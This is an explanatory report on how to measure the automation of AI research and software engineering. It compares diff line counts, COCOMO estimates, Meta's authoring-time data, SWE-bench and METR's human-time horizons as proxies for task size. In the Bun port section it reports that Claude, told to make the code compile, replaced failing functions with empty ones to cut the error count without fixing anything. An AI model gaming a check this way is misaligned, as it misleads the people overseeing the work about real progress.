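# Measuring the Automation of AI Research and Software Engineering: Proxies for Task Size

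## What is the size of a task, and why measure it?

AI research automation is the use of AI to do parts of the work of developing AI systems, including engineering. Staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already give coding and other jobs to models the companies have built, and use the results to build the next ones. Judging how far this has gone, and whether it makes AI research faster, requires measuring amounts of work, which nobody can observe directly. People instead count things such as lines of code, completed tasks, or the hours a person would have needed. Every such count relies on an assumption about task size, which in the broadest sense means how much work a task takes.

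### How a change reaches the code

Many of the counts come from records that software teams keep anyway. A change to a program usually begins when a user reports a fault or a colleague asks for a new feature. A programmer or an AI system takes a separate copy of the codebase (all of a project's source code), works out where the change belongs and edits the files. Version-control software then compares the edited copy with the original and produces a diff, a record of the lines added and removed. Changing one word in a line normally produces two entries, one for removing the old line and one for adding the new line.

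Next the author opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the change into the shared code. Automated tests run on it. Usually a second person reads the diff and asks for corrections, sometimes over several rounds. Once the reviewer approves, someone merges the change, and everyone else's later work builds on it. Some pull requests are never merged, and teams later reverse some of the changes they merge.

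The records of a software project contain many things to count, such as lines, files, pull requests, approvals and merges, but much less information about the rest of the job. An afternoon spent reading old code, two abandoned attempts, or a conversation that showed the request made no sense may leave nothing in the diff.

### What AI research consists of

Writing code is only one part of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas and choose among them, such as whether a technique might improve performance or what causes some odd behaviour in a model. They then design experiments, which in this scheme includes writing and debugging the code and collecting the data. The third stage is running the experiments. This can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run occupies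 many machines, and people have to watch it for signs of failure and intervene. Finally, researchers analyse the results, which feed the next round of ideas. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research organisation Epoch AI, and their accounts add communication and studying other people's work.

Job titles at AI companies reflect a similar division. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It distinguishes the tasks of research scientists (forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results, deciding which experiments get computing power) from those of research engineers (implementing experiments, fixing bugs, finding efficiency gains, building datasets). The two roles overlap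 in practice, but pull requests come mostly from the engineering tasks, so a count of merged pull requests gives little information about the choice of what to try.

The two documents also define automation differently. Toner and colleagues define automated AI R&D (research and development) as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D, and they limit AI R&D to work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Chan and colleagues count any use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, and they include research on safety and security. Chan and colleagues' definition suits measurement better because it leaves open whether automation speeds anything up, whereas Toner and colleagues' definition excludes uses of AI that don't accelerate progress.

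### Three meanings of size

Preparing a wedding for 150 guests includes addressing the envelopes, drawing up the seating plan and writing a short toast. The figures below for these three jobs are invented, but most people who have helped at a wedding will recognise them.

| Job | Volume of output | Human effort | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressing envelopes | 1,500 words | 4 hours | Low |
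| Seating plan | 300 words | 10 hours | Moderate |
| Toast | 200 words | 2 hours | High |

The envelopes are the biggest job by volume of output, which is how much finished material a job produces. The seating plan is the biggest by human effort, the time a person has to put in, because it takes so many telephone calls. The toast is the biggest by difficulty, which is how likely a competent person is to do the job badly even with plenty of time. Each column puts a different job at the top, and none of them gives the "real" size.

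Effort and difficulty also depend on who does the task, while volume depends only on the product. The bride's mother, who knows which cousins are not on speaking terms, might finish the seating plan in an hour, but the list of names would be the same length whoever wrote it. Likewise, a programmer who knows a codebase well may need less effort to make the same change than one who first opened it this morning.

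AI research shows the same split. According to Owen's summary of his interviews, high-level planning takes relatively little dedicated time but requires deep reasoning and is crucial to a project's productivity, while monitoring training runs is often repetitive and takes a great deal of time. Planning is therefore the larger task if size means difficulty, even though monitoring takes more hours. An AI system that took over all the monitoring would save researchers many hours but still leave them the hardest part of the job.

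Writers on the subject sometimes mix these meanings. Toner and colleagues rank AI research tasks in levels, from software and hardware engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and ideation, to strategy and leadership at the top. The ranking combines sophistication, time horizon, the scope of information involved, the experience a human worker would need and the apparent difficulty of automation. A single ranking works only if these properties rise together, and their workshop report gives an example where they may not. Architecting a new software system, at the bottom level, may require more sophistication than carrying out a simple experiment, one level up. The report also says it would be especially valuable to know the "size & sophistication" of the tasks that companies delegate to AI, but it offers no unit of size. The heuristics it suggests are how often humans review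 or intervene, and the fraction of improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship. Both are reasonable to ask about, but they concern independence and credit more than volume, effort or difficulty.

### Capability, extent and acceleration

A company that says its model can debug training code is making a claim about capability. Saying that its engineers routinely give their debugging to the model is a claim about the extent of automation, and saying that the next model will arrive sooner is a claim about acceleration. News reports and company statements often don't distinguish these claims, though each needs its own evidence.

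AI systems can usually do a task before people use them for it. Toner and colleagues therefore treat benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as leading indicators of automation, and information about what happens inside companies as a trailing indicator. The delay between capability and use can persist. Owen mentions that some researchers need to know the details of an implementation closely and might lose that familiarity by delegating the work. He also mentions the computing power used by AI agents (systems that work through many steps by themselves, using tools such as a code editor), particularly when they run their own experiments.

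The step from extent to acceleration is the more contentious one, and the workshop report describes several ways it could go:

- In the "explosion" version, AI takes over a growing fraction of the research, the faster research yields better AI, and the gains compound.
- In the "fizzle" version the fraction grows just the same, but each round of work yields too little improvement to drive the next, and capabilities level off.
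- A third model borrows Amdahl's law from computer science: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less once the other parts hold it back. If AI did half of a team's sequential work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the team would at most double its speed.
- In the "expanding pie" model, progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, so people stay central even though research may move very fast.

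A rising share of automated work is consistent with all four. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds the possibility that the field needs more automation just to keep up its present pace.

Anthropic's own rules contained this ambiguity. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its changelog. Version 3.1 adopted the first meaning. A footnote in the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), distinguishes the two because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In the footnote's example, a normal year brings three times as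 much computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If each researcher instead did twice as much work, the gain might be far smaller.

### Proxies and how they fail

A proxy is something easy to count that stands in for something hard to observe. A town might estimate how much its residents read by counting library loans. The count misses books that people buy and includes borrowed books that nobody opens, but it takes almost no effort and may still rise and fall with reading.

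Whether a proxy captures the size of a task is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what its users think it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where it applies to measures of traits such as intelligence and anxiety. One can compare a proxy with an independent measure of the same thing, look for irrelevant factors that change it, and test whether it predicts what it should. A proxy can be valid for one purpose but not for another. For example, the number of lines in a diff measures the volume of a change fairly directly, but using it to measure effort requires justification.

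Tests of AI systems have a validity problem that starts with the choice of tasks. Many useful tasks are what Toner and colleagues call "messy", meaning that the instructions are imprecise, success is hard to measure, or the work depends on a lot of context or on dealing with other people. Evaluations contain few such tasks because cleaner ones are easier to specify and to grade repeatedly. Chan and colleagues conclude that rising scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

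Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops measuring well once it is used as a target. If a town funds its library by the number of loans, the librarian can shorten the loan period so that a reader has to borrow the same book three times instead of once. A programmer whose bonus depends on merged pull requests can split one change into five. With AI, the incentive can also affect the system itself, because developers may train a model on the kind of test others use to judge it. Its score can then rise faster than its usefulness.

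A recent proposal shows both problems at a much larger scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared capability thresholds across the industry and proposed perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of ten means, roughly, that the model is as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI describes perplexity as its closest approximation of "model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays the news site TechCrunch. Both are objections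 to perplexity's construct validity. Goodhart's law suggests a further problem, since a developer held to a perplexity limit would have good reason to improve its models through the techniques that perplexity misses.

### Who needs the numbers

AI developers have tied some of their safety commitments to measures of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024, and the company must then have stronger security controls in place. Either of two indicators meets the "Critical" threshold. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, and the lagging indicator is an improvement of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At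 "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way.

Anthropic's threshold is similar. It is met if models could fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Both companies therefore define their upper thresholds by capability or acceleration. A high share of AI-written code is evidence of extent and would not by itself meet either threshold.

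Applying such definitions is hard. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that one of its models had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, it admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgment than it would like. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post of May 2026, criticizes OpenAI's lagging test more sharply, arguing that nobody can measure it as written because the framework defines neither a "generational improvement" nor "several months". The post proposes instead to halt development once models succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two months. This would be easier to check, but it would replace a test of acceleration with a test of capability and make the whole safeguard depend on human effort as the measure of task size.

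Governments have to decide on rules, and Chan and colleagues mention reporting requirements, minimum levels of human involvement in AI research, and regulatory thresholds that keep step with the actual pace of automation. American policy proposals have since increased the need for such measurements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out principles for AI legislation. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), they include speed limits on AI self-improvement and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a frontier model to train its successors. A speed limit requires an agreed way of measuring speed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills in Congress that would have a new regulator set up evaluations of advanced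 AI and would let the government block dangerous models. Meanwhile, uncertainty about the pace of progress makes planning difficult. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), decades of progress could happen in years if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next one easier, but nobody yet knows whether this will happen.

Forecasters want the same data for a different purpose, but mostly cannot get it. The companies hold the best evidence, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes. They release parts of it voluntarily, and Toner and colleagues note that the companies may have an incentive to choose the parts that attract investment.

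Better access might not settle the central dispute. The workshop's participants tended to expect either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or a slower climb to an early plateau, and each camp could explain away the other's evidence. If AI failed at a task, the first camp could blame poor software tools that someone would soon improve. The second camp could respond to a growing list of automated tasks by saying that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check. To address that objection, researchers would have to define task size and record the kind and size of the automated tasks, as well as counting them.

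## Do lines of code and files touched track the work?

Diff size is the easiest thing to count in a software project's records. Anyone with access to the codebase can look it up for every merged change without asking the programmers anything. People have used it as a proxy for human effort for about fifty years.

### What the counts include

A diff counts each edited line twice, so editing 2,000 lines gives a total of 4,000. Version-control software also lists the files touched and groups the edits into hunks, which are contiguous blocks of changed lines. Git, the most widely used such program, by default displays three unchanged lines on either side of an edit and joins two edits into one hunk if these margins meet. The number of hunks therefore depends partly on a display setting.

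A fourth measure, churn, has two meanings. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) uses it for the total number of lines added and deleted. Elsewhere it means new code that is soon rewritten or deleted, often within a few weeks, which comes closer to measuring wasted work.

Several routine events change these counts a great deal while taking almost no effort:

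| Event | Lines added and deleted | Files | Hunks | Code soon rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a library makes a tool regenerate a long list of dependencies | Often thousands | One more | Many | Rises with each regeneration |
| Moving a file without editing it | None if Git recognises the move, otherwise twice the file's length | One or two | None or two | None, or the whole file if it was new |
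| Renaming a function mentioned on 2,000 lines | 4,000 | Every file that mentions it | Up to 2,000 | Includes any recent lines that mention it |
| A formatting tool re-indents a file | Up to twice the file's length, or none if the count ignores spaces | One | Few but large | Includes any recent lines in the file |
| Copying a 200-line function | 200 | One | One | None |

Careful analysts leave out generated files, turn on detection of moved files and ignore changes in spacing. Two teams with different exclusion rules will report different totals for the same month's work. Copied code is harder to exclude. Git can search for copies but doesn't by default, and 200 copied lines with ten of them altered look much like 200 new lines.

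### Three changes compared

Suppose one programmer makes three changes in a week. The first uses a tool to rename something across the whole codebase. The second fixes a bug that appears only when many people use the program at once, and the third adds a new feature.

| Change | Lines | Files | Hunks | Human effort | Lines per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rename | 4,000 | 300 | 1,600 | 10 minutes | 24,000 |
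| Fix | 12 | 1 | 2 | 16 hours | Less than 1 |
| Feature | 300 | 5 | 12 | 8 hours | About 38 |

Ranking the tasks by lines, files or hunks puts the rename first and the fix last, but ranking them by effort reverses that order. An exclusion rule could remove the rename, since a program can recognise that the same word changed 2,000 times. No similar rule would help with the fix, because the programmer spent nearly all of the 16 hours ruling out wrong explanations, and the 12-line diff would look the same if finding the fault had taken two minutes.

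Such cases could cancel out over a year, so that line counts still give a fair idea of the effort. People who had to set budgets for software projects were the first to study this with data.

### Predicting effort from size

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American company TRW, published the best-known answer in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, came from data on 63 finished projects. Its basic form, for small teams doing familiar kinds of work, is

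effort in person-months = 2.4 × KLOC^1.05,

where KLOC is the length of the finished program in thousands of lines. For 10,000 lines, 10^1.05 is about 11.2, and multiplying by 2.4 gives about 27 person-months. The exponent is slightly above one, so a program twice as long needs a little more than twice the effort. Boehm didn't think that length alone was enough. A fuller version of the model multiplies the result by 15 factors, such as the ability of the programmers and how reliable the product has to be.

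COCOMO needs a line count before anybody has written the program, and the count depends on the programming language. Allan Albrecht of IBM had proposed function points in 1979 as a way around both problems. They measure what a program does for its users. An analyst counts the inputs, outputs, queries and stored files, and weights each by its complexity. In principle, the same program gets the same score in any language.

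Chris Kemerer tested both approaches in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models* (1987), using 15 completed business projects whose actual effort he knew. Basic COCOMO's estimates were wrong by about 600% on average and were nearly always too high, while function point estimates were wrong by about 100%. COCOMO's estimates still accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in effort between projects. Longer programs did take more work, but Boehm's figures for months of work per thousand lines did not hold at another organisation. Kemerer concluded that users have to calibrate such models on their own past projects.

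This result is more favourable to line counts than the three changes above might suggest. Whole projects average over thousands of changes, and their developers wrote code by hand under fairly stable conditions. Calibration works only while those conditions last. Function points have become less popular. Beller, Park and colleagues (2025) write in *What's DAT?* that function points are costly to produce, may still be inaccurate, and suit a style of advance planning that short development cycles have largely replaced.

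### Recording the time each change takes

Beller and colleagues at Meta built a way to time individual code changes, or diffs, instead of estimating the effort from their size. Diff Authoring Time (DAT) is the time an engineer actively spends at the computer on one diff. Software on the engineer's machine records which program is in the foreground and whether anyone is using the mouse or keyboard. The version-control system records each commit, or saved set of edits. The algorithm assigns a stretch of active work in the code editor to the next commit made there, and the commit to the diff it ends up in. It also adds a few minutes of work in other coding tools immediately beforehand.

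To check the results, researchers filmed engineers working on about 20 diffs and timed the work by hand. The automatic figures had an average accuracy of over 90%, and where the two disagreed, the video often showed that the human timers had made the mistake. DAT is still a minimum, because it leaves out meetings, sketches on paper and any editing that never leads to a commit. For the two-day fix, DAT would include hours spent reading code in the editor, but very little of the time spent thinking or studying error logs elsewhere.

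Diffs at Meta take about 50 minutes on average, across the 87% the system could cover, according to the trade publication LeadDev. But the times are heavily skewed, with most diffs quick and a few very long. Meta caps the top 1% of values before averaging.

Beller and colleagues control for size when they compare authoring times, because bigger diffs take longer to write. When they tested a new version of a testing tool, which reports a certain kind of mistake while the engineer is still typing, they compared diffs only with others that changed the same number of files. The new version saved 22% of authoring time for diffs that changed one or two files, 19% for three and 24% for four. In another study, of a feature that spares engineers some repetitive code, they adjusted for lines of code, the engineer's length of service, the organisation and the month, and still found a difference of 33%.

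So diff size is related to time, or there would be no need to control for it. But one tool improvement can change the time by a fifth or a third without changing the size. A company that judged the new testing tool by lines per engineer might have missed most of its benefit.

### Size and estimated time in SWE-bench

The best-known data on size and time for AI's own test tasks come from SWE-bench. This benchmark gives an AI system a real fault report or request, together with the codebase as it stood at the time, and runs tests on the change that the system produces. Each task has a reference fix, the change that a human programmer originally made. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators had checked. The annotators also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the codebase. Brand and Denain (2025),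 in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, compared these estimates with the size of the reference fixes:

| Estimated time | Tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | – |

Each band's upper limit is four times the previous band's, and the average number of lines roughly triples from one band to the next. Brand and Denain say the estimates correlate well with the amount of code changed, and the averages support this claim.

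These averages are limited evidence that size tracks time, for three reasons. First, they don't show how much individual tasks overlap, and would rise in the same way even if every time band contained many 12-line fixes. Judged by length alone, the two-day fix from the example would fall in the band of 15 minutes to an hour. Second, the times are estimates. Third, the annotators' labels referred to size, with "trivial changes" for the shortest band and "small changes" for the next. An annotator who assumes a short diff is a quick job will produce a correlation between size and estimated time even if size and actual time are unrelated.

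The third reason is that the few measured times vary widely. Brand and Denain report that METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had engineers fix six of the issues. Annotators had put four of these in the under-15-minute band, but they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. That is a tenfold range, though four tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion, and it isn't known how well the engineers knew the code.

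The number of files touched is an even weaker measure of task size than lines of code here. *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* (Ganhotra, 2025) found that the reference fix changes a single file in 429 of the 500 tasks, so file count can't distinguish between 86% of them. The tasks are also generally small, with reference fixes averaging about 17 changed lines in the sample used for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

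Benchmark builders have used the size of code changes to make their tests easier or harder. Newell lists limits of one file, three hunks and 25 changed lines for SWE-bench Lite, a cheaper version of the original. Scale AI excluded changes of ten lines or fewer from its harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The remaining changes have a mean of 107 lines and a median of 55, and span about four files on average (Raykar, 2025). Because the mean is nearly twice the median, a minority of very large changes must account for much of the total.

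A minimum size like this excludes the typical fix in SWE-bench Verified's shortest time band, and probably makes the average task harder. But it selects for the amount of code changed, so it excludes a five-line correction that takes a week to find and includes a routine 60-line addition.

### Size and the success of AI systems

Some researchers have compared the size of a change with how often AI systems succeed at it. *XAgent* (2026), which presents a system for fixing reported faults, defines an issue's complexity as the human effort needed to fix it. But it measures complexity by the number of hunks, functions and lines in the reference fix, which reflect the volume of code. The share of issues that the AI systems resolve falls steadily as the number of lines rises. This is evidence that issues with longer fixes are harder for AI, but it doesn't show how long a person would have needed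 to fix them.

*OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark covering several programming languages, measures task size by adding the number of files, the number of hunks and a tenth of the number of lines. By this measure the C++ tasks are the largest and the Python tasks the smallest, with Java in between, and this order matches how AI systems perform. Three languages can be ordered in only six ways, so the match is weak evidence. The formula scores the three changes above at 2,300 for the automatic rename, 47 for the feature and about 4 for the fix.

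In the most thorough study, Al-Haque and Johnson trained statistical models on 45,769 tasks that one AI model had attempted several times each. The statistical models predicted success from properties of the reference fix, the codebase and the written instructions. The best of them ranked a task the AI had solved at least once as easier than a task it had never solved 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It explained 41% of the variation in how often attempts succeeded, compared with 17% for a simple linear model, so the relationship is far from linear.

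The three most informative properties were the number of lines deleted, the number of hunks, and the average gap between hunks. Larger values of all three were associated with failure. Al-Haque and Johnson had dropped total lines and total files beforehand because those totals overlapped too much with the other measures, so the study does not show that they are useless. It does suggest that how scattered a change is matters a great deal. *RepoRescue* (2026), a study of AI systems repairing whole codebases that no longer work with newer software, supports this. The size of the codebase explained only part of the difficulty, and the harder cases required changes that kept assumptions consistent across several files.

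Properties of the codebase alone predicted success almost as well as properties of the fix did (84% against 85% on the same test). The task the model predicted to be hardest needed only a moderate amount of new code, but its project had an unusually large number of top-level folders. This result may be partly an artefact of how Al-Haque and Johnson divided their data. They split it by task, so tasks from one project could appear in both the training and the test data, and the model could have learned to recognise particular projects. They also caution that all the attempts came from a single AI system, working mostly on Python code, and that another system might search large codebases better.

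Even with all this information, more than half of the variation in success remains unexplained. Some of it is chance, since on 17.7% of the tasks the same system succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The predictions also rely on the reference fix, which isn't available until the work is done.

### The Bun port

Before AI could write code, a large amount of it meant that somebody had spent time on it, because a person can type and check only so many lines in a day. A large amount of code no longer implies a minimum amount of human time. The clearest example is the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from one programming language to another.

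*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner converted Bun from Zig to Rust using an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic makes the model, owns Bun and employs Sumner. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Eleven days after starting, Sumner merged a complete Rust version that passed all of Bun's tests on every platform. He was the only engineer and supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at once.

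COCOMO's basic formula gives about 1,760 person-months for a program of this length (2.4 × 535.496^1.05), or almost 147 years of work for one person. Boehm's person-month has 152 hours, so eleven eight-hour days are about 0.6 person-months. Taken at face value, these figures imply that AI multiplied one engineer's output by about 3,000.

This comparison is unfair to the human side. In a port, the old code already specifies what every part of the new code has to do. Bun also had a test suite with over a million individual checks, written in a third language, that could run unchanged on the new version. COCOMO's figure includes designing the program, which the port didn't require. Boehm's correction for adapted software weights design at 40% and coding and integration at 30% each. With no redesign, it reduces the effective length to 60% of the actual length and the estimate to about 1,030 person-months.

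Sumner's own estimate is much lower still, at 36 person-months. He thinks three engineers who knew the codebase thoroughly would have needed about a year. COCOMO's figure is almost 50 times as high, so most of the apparent 3,000-fold gain comes from the formula. Using Sumner's estimate, the gain would be about 60-fold. This is one man's estimate, and it concerns his employer's product, but he is well placed to judge because he wrote the first version of Bun himself in a year without AI.

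Even the 60-fold figure should be interpreted carefully, because Sumner says nobody would have done the port by hand. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old version's faults one at a time. So although the AI produced something that would have taken three engineers a year, it didn't free them from a year of work.

The size of the job is also uncertain. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, the Rust code has about 780,000, and the pull request added more than a million. Putting these three numbers into COCOMO gives roughly 1,760, 2,600 and 3,400 person-months for the same work.

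The breakdown of the eleven days is more informative than the total. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three files. Writing the code took about two days, with Claude producing up to 1,300 lines a minute, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. At that point almost all the code had been written, but Sumner says none of it worked. When he tried to compile it (turn it into a program the computer can run), he got about 16,000 errors. Once it compiled and ran, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 still did.

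Sumner tracked his progress by counting errors and failing tests, which were better proxies for the remaining work than lines would have been. But these counts were also subject to Goodhart's law. When he asked Claude to make everything compile, it began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty ones, which lowered the error count without fixing anything, so he had to change the instructions.

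The whole job used 690 million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or nearly 900 for every line of Rust in the final program. A line of code usually takes ten or twenty tokens. The rest went to reviews, failed attempts and corrections, so even for the AI, most of the work does not appear in the finished code. The job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Few changes come with a complete specification and a million checks, so the port is weak evidence of how fast AI could build something new. It does show that the number of lines no longer puts a lower limit on the human effort behind them. The same shift has begun in ordinary work. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz et al., 2026) cites figures from Meta showing that the number of diffs per developer rose by half in a year and the code in each diff more than doubled,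 mostly because of AI agents. Each developer thus accounts for over three times as much code as a year before, and a COCOMO-style model calibrated on the earlier year would estimate that each developer's effort had also more than tripled.

### Where the counts remain useful

Line and file counts are still good measures of the change itself. The number of files and hunks shows how widely a change is spread. Research on predicting software faults, summarised by Al-Haque and Johnson, finds that this spread separates faulty changes from sound ones more consistently than the volume of the change does. A team deciding which of today's 50 pull requests deserve a second reviewer could reasonably start with the most widely spread.

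Lines of code can also serve as a proxy for the reviewer's effort rather than the author's. If AI doubles the length of the average diff, reviewers have twice as many lines to check, however much effort those lines took to write. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues note that Meta has responded with systems that automatically approve low-risk changes so that people can concentrate on the others. The proxy is still imperfect, since a reviewer can skim 4,000 lines of automatic renaming but may need an hour for the 12-line fix.

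Size counts also help make other comparisons fair. Meta's experiments compared authoring times among diffs that touched the same number of files, and the same precaution makes sense for claims that AI has made programmers faster. If changes also became smaller, a shorter average time per change may mean only that people now split their work differently.

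## How is a task measured by the time a person would need?

The most direct way to measure the human effort a task takes is to pay people to do it and time them. METR based its best-known measure of AI, the time horizon, on such timings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which is the time people take to complete tasks that a model completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster than the person.

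### Timing the people

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, nearly all of them from three suites:

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps of software work) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR employees, timed in a web app |
| HCAST (software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside contractors, or researchers' estimates |
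| RE-Bench (machine learning research engineering) | 7 | 8 hours | A fixed time limit |

One of the shortest tasks is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. In a 56-minute task, the worker writes a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the worker takes a program that tests trading strategies and makes it run 30 times as fast.

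For HCAST, METR hired skilled people, called baseliners, and timed them on the test tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. Their recorded times included reading the instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

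When several baseliners completed a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times. If two people needed two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary mean is five. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and it predicted the models' success better. One of the paper's main authors says in a January 2026 note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026) that ordinary means would have made the averages about 25% longer.

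Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. Of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. METR left out the rest because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or a payment scheme that made it profitable to give up early and try something else. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. Ignoring such attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where often fewer than half of the people who tried succeeded.

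METR had no usable baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated their length from informal test runs and the times of similar tasks. For RE-Bench, METR reversed the usual procedure by fixing the time and measuring the score. Baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, and METR used the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark. The eight hours are therefore a time limit, and nobody knows how long a person would need to reach that score without one.

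### Fitting the curve

METR then gives the same tasks to AI models. Each model runs inside a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR now runs each model six times per task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes new results.

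The results go into a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve that falls from almost 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t))).

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, or how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks in large families of similar tasks get less weight in the fit. For example, a task from a family of four counts half as much as a task on its own.

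Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from four to eight. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is simply the change per doubling of task length. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling:

| Human time | Doublings needed to reach 4 hours | Doublings × 0.6 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |
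| 8 hours | −1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 48 minutes | 2.31 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 2.4 | 92% |

An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing this by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about five times (2^2.31) shorter than 4 hours, or about 48 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the general formula for the horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). Here β is the slope against the natural logarithm of task length, so 0.6 per doubling becomes 0.87.

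The example is typical of the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. METR cannot measure horizons at 99% reliability. To do so, by the January note's estimate, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

The 50% chance is also an average across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

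### What human time adds to line counts

Measuring tasks by the time a person would need correctly ranks the 12-line fix from the earlier example above the 4,000-line rename, because the time includes reading and abandoned attempts. This measure also works for tasks that produce no code, such as finding a fact in a folder of reports.

METR also limits what counts as one task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. By this rule, Sumner's estimate of 36 person-months for the Bun port doesn't make it a 36-month task, since dozens of copies of Claude could do much of the work in parallel.

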